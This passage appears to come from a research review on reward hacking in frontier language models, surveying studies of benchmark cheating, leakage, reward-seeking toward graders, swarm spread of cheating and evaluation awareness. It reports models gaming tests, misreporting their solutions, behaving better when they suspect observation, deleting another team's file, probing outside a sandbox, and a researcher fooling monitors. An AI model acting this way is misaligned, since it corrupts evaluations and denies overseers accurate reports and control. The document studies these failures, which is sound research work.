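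Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor judged that in 63 percent of the successful runs, the model had retrieved a known fix instead of working it out. This is leakage, a different kind of exploit from the one ImpossibleBench measured, and the two studies also used different methods.

METR's tests include some of the highest cheating rates for recent models, though they do not show a trend. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to Rogero, it found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode in about 80 percent of attempts. According to URIBurner's automated summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more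 involved cheating. In June, METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

#### Why the studies may disagree

Some of the disagreement could arise even if models had exactly the same disposition. Suppose that a model looks for an exploit only when it gets stuck. Then

exploit rate = P(gets stuck) × P(finds an exploit) × P(uses it).

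Suppose a weaker model gets stuck on 80 percent of ordinary tasks and finds an exploit in a quarter of those, while a stronger model gets stuck on 20 percent and finds an exploit in three quarters of those. Both use half of the exploits they find. The weaker model then hacks 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 10 percent of ordinary tasks and the stronger one hacks 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 7.5 percent, so the hacking rate falls with capability. On impossible tasks both models always get stuck, so the rate rises with capability, from 12.5 to 37.5 percent.

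This would explain why rates rise with capability on ImpossibleBench, and perhaps why they fall on SpecBench, if stronger models can solve its tasks. It also fits Thaman's finding that every model exploited harder versions of the same tasks more often. It cannot explain why Claude models were an exception on ImpossibleBench, or why GPT models were an exception in Cursor's results. Those exceptions suggest that each developer's training matters too. AISI likewise concluded from its own results that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially affect cheating.

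The choice of denominator can greatly change a cheating rate. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. CAISI found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs, and a second audit found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs. Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 tasks and found it in 37.1 percent of successful runs.

CAISI's figure is a share of all logs, so the fair comparison is with all of Kouremetis's runs. The models passed 41.5 percent of tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating, so 15.4 percent of all runs were successful cheats. That is still about 50 times CAISI's figure. Newer models, different access to the internet and closer auditing could all have contributed to the difference, but the published rates alone don't show how much each one did.

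Most detection methods miss some exploits. When METR looked for exploits in o3's runs in 2025, it first picked out runs with unusually high scores. It then read every run on the affected tasks and found far more exploits, because many attempts had failed and so had not earned high scores. A method that finds only successful exploits will show a rise as models get better at carrying them out, even if the models attempt them no more often.

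Capability can also be hard to measure separately from cheating, as METR's conflicting time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Counting successful exploits toward a benchmark score makes a model that cheats look more capable, which pushes the trend upward on a chart of exploit rate against score. Counting them as failures makes the model look less capable and pushes the trend downward. METR had to use other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of competing models.

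Most of these studies test one agent at a time, but agents increasingly work in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated in 94 percent of cases after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44 percent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 percent among the rest. An exploit rate measured on a model working alone could therefore seriously underestimate how often the same model cheats in a team.

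### Do models learn to aim at the grader?

A more general explanation for rising exploit rates could be that training teaches models to care about whatever scores them. The essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that this is likely whenever rewards are imperfect on some training tasks, because on those tasks a model that thinks about the limits of its evaluation gets more reward than one that is only helpful and honest.

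Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They call a model reward-seeking if it adjusts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. In one of their examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model returned 4.

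Reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable way to measure this, because a model can act on a belief about what the grader wants without writing it down. Telling the model what the grader wants is also unreliable, because the model may not believe it. Højmark and colleagues instead trained models on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and textbooks, that presented the claim as fact.

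They made two copies of each model. For example, one copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) and that OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. The grader gap is

rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second.

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The gap would be zero for a model that ignores both parties and negative for one that follows the leadership. The opposing preference is needed because a model that had read only about the grader might use more comprehensions on the assumption that users also wanted them.

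The researchers applied this test to several saved checkpoints from one capabilities-focused training run of o3. The grader gap tended to grow from early checkpoints to late ones. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as the user and the leadership, the gap stayed small.

The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, a model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it could not finish the task without it. Whether the late checkpoint kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task, while the early checkpoint's behaviour depended on this much less. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report to a regulator, gave similar results.

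Højmark and colleagues checked whether the gap measured what they intended by applying the test to a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. Its gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

This is the best evidence so far that training can make a model more reward-seeking, because it compares versions of one model with each other. But it covers one run of an old model, and the checkpoints had received no safety training, so the finished model may have behaved differently. Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without taking a grader into account, and a reward-seeking model will behave well if it predicts that good behaviour will score highly.

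If the pattern holds for newer models, it should affect every class in which a language model can work out what scores it, such as a program, a learned judge or a person. It would have little effect on a network that controls a simulated robot and has no concept of a grader.

### Low rates in the newest models

Some of the newest models rarely take an obvious shortcut. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark with planted opportunities to cheat. The model cheated in almost no runs in most environments, and in about 10 percent of runs on average. The model with the next lowest rate, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30 percent.

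peralice then took an environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat and added one line to the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The cheating rate fell from 34 percent to 7 percent. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57 percent without it and 53 percent with it).

The line did not forbid anything, so Fable 5.2 seems to behave better when it believes someone is checking. If so, its low scores on other planted temptations are less reassuring, since it might recognise many of them as tests without such a line. But peralice calls the work very tentative. The result comes from one environment, and peralice chose the line because it had seemed the most revealing in an earlier experiment.

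Two further findings suggest that the low average overstates the improvement. In some runs that the graders had flagged, Fable 5.2 described its solution as legitimate, so peralice first suspected a false alarm, but the code used different numbers from the ones the model had reported. Fable 5.2 also exploited weaknesses in an ordinary Terminal-Bench task that nobody had designed to tempt it. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5.

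Anthropic's own tests point to the same difficulty with Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the company's audit transcripts, a judge found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema criticizes Anthropic for not reporting which way this shifted the model's choices, or by how much.

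Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a larger comparison that appeared in December, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) report some of the other figures.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
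|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would have an average cheating rate of 0.8 percent. Cawley (2026) covered the results for TechRadar on 6 December in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, under the description "The end of reward hacking?"

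That seems premature, because Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate here but differed threefold in peralice's test, so a rate from one benchmark doesn't carry over to the other. Gray Swan's definition is also wider than most. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using. Deleting it was careless or worse, but it need not exploit any weakness in the scoring.

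The results count against the idea that exploit rates must rise with capability, because GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable public models, had the lowest rate. But a low rate on a recognisable test could mean either that a model has stopped cheating or that it has become better at recognising tests and not cheating on them. METR anticipated this problem in June, when it said that a sharp drop in misbehaviour in later models might make it more concerned. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because this showed that OpenAI could detect such behaviour.

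### How strong is the evidence for each class?

Simulator exploits almost certainly make up a smaller share of reward hacking cases than they once did, because much training has moved from simulated bodies to language models. Nobody seems to have measured whether their rate has changed. Longer training can uncover exploits that shorter training misses, as when hide-and-seek agents eventually learned box surfing. Learned world models are also creating new opportunities for simulator exploits. Many cases probably go unreported, because collections of anecdotes favour strange or funny behaviour, and an engineer whose policy fails on a real robot may correct the simulator without telling anyone.

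Opportunities to exploit sensors have probably become more common, because many coding tasks now reward speed and therefore depend on a timer. SOL-ExecBench caught many exploits among its agents' submissions, but this can't establish a trend without the same test on weaker agents. The 87 incidents of metric spoofing among the 3,607 user reports are weak evidence in either direction, because users who trust a false measurement won't report it.

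There is far more evidence about exploits of scoring programs than about any other class. Their share of published cases has risen, partly because researchers have built so many benchmarks to look for them. The studies conflict on the exploit rate, and some of the newest models have the lowest rates.

The evidence that exploits are becoming more sophisticated is stronger. Simple learning systems found exploits by accident, whereas Rogero describes recent models that reason explicitly about the grader and use exploits with more steps. Thaman found an explicit written rationale in 72 percent of exploits. Researchers are more likely to publish ingenious exploits than dull ones, so these examples are also a biased sample, but several would have been beyond any model of a few years ago.

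Leakage in particular should become more common as models grow more capable, unless someone closes the leaks. A model that can search the web, read a project's history and decrypt a file, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with BrowseComp, has more places to find an answer. Warnings may also change how models cheat. When Kouremetis gave models increasingly strict instructions not to cheat, their overall tendency to do so fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but the remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test's infrastructure. The instructions increased cheating in four of the models.

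The trend is harder to predict for learned judges because they improve along with the models they grade. Larger reward models slowed the loss of true reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that exploitation need not become more common if developers keep improving their judges. The o3 checkpoints suggest that it might, since a model that is more sensitive to its grader's preferences is more likely to learn a judge's weaknesses. Neither experiment compares current models with current judges. Public cases are also scarce because most reward models are private, and the cases that surface tend to be conspicuous, like the one involving goblins.

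There are good reasons to expect more exploits of human raters as models take on work that people can't easily check, but the direct evidence is thin. The best-known experiment on RLHF had serious bugs, and the Transluce study did not measure a trend across models. Sycophancy made up 9.1 percent of the user reports, more than reward hacking, but people who are successfully misled don't report it. Asking the models is not a reliable way to find the missing cases. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to their attempts to cheat when asked, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Published cases probably undercount exploits of human raters more than any other class.

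Exploits of the training or testing code have the fewest cases and the clearest link to ability. Eurisko found one in the early 1980s, but only because it could edit its own records. Today's agents sometimes have to break out of a sandbox first, which weaker models could not do. In one of AISI's tests, a misconfigured task was impossible to solve, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. Models may still have room to improve at such exploits. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who took the place of an AI model and fooled existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

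Nobody can give a rate for this class, because developers do not publish how many training runs they have searched or what they found. The attack on Hugging Face became public because it had a victim outside OpenAI. If an agent altered scores on its developer's own servers, no one outside the company could report it.
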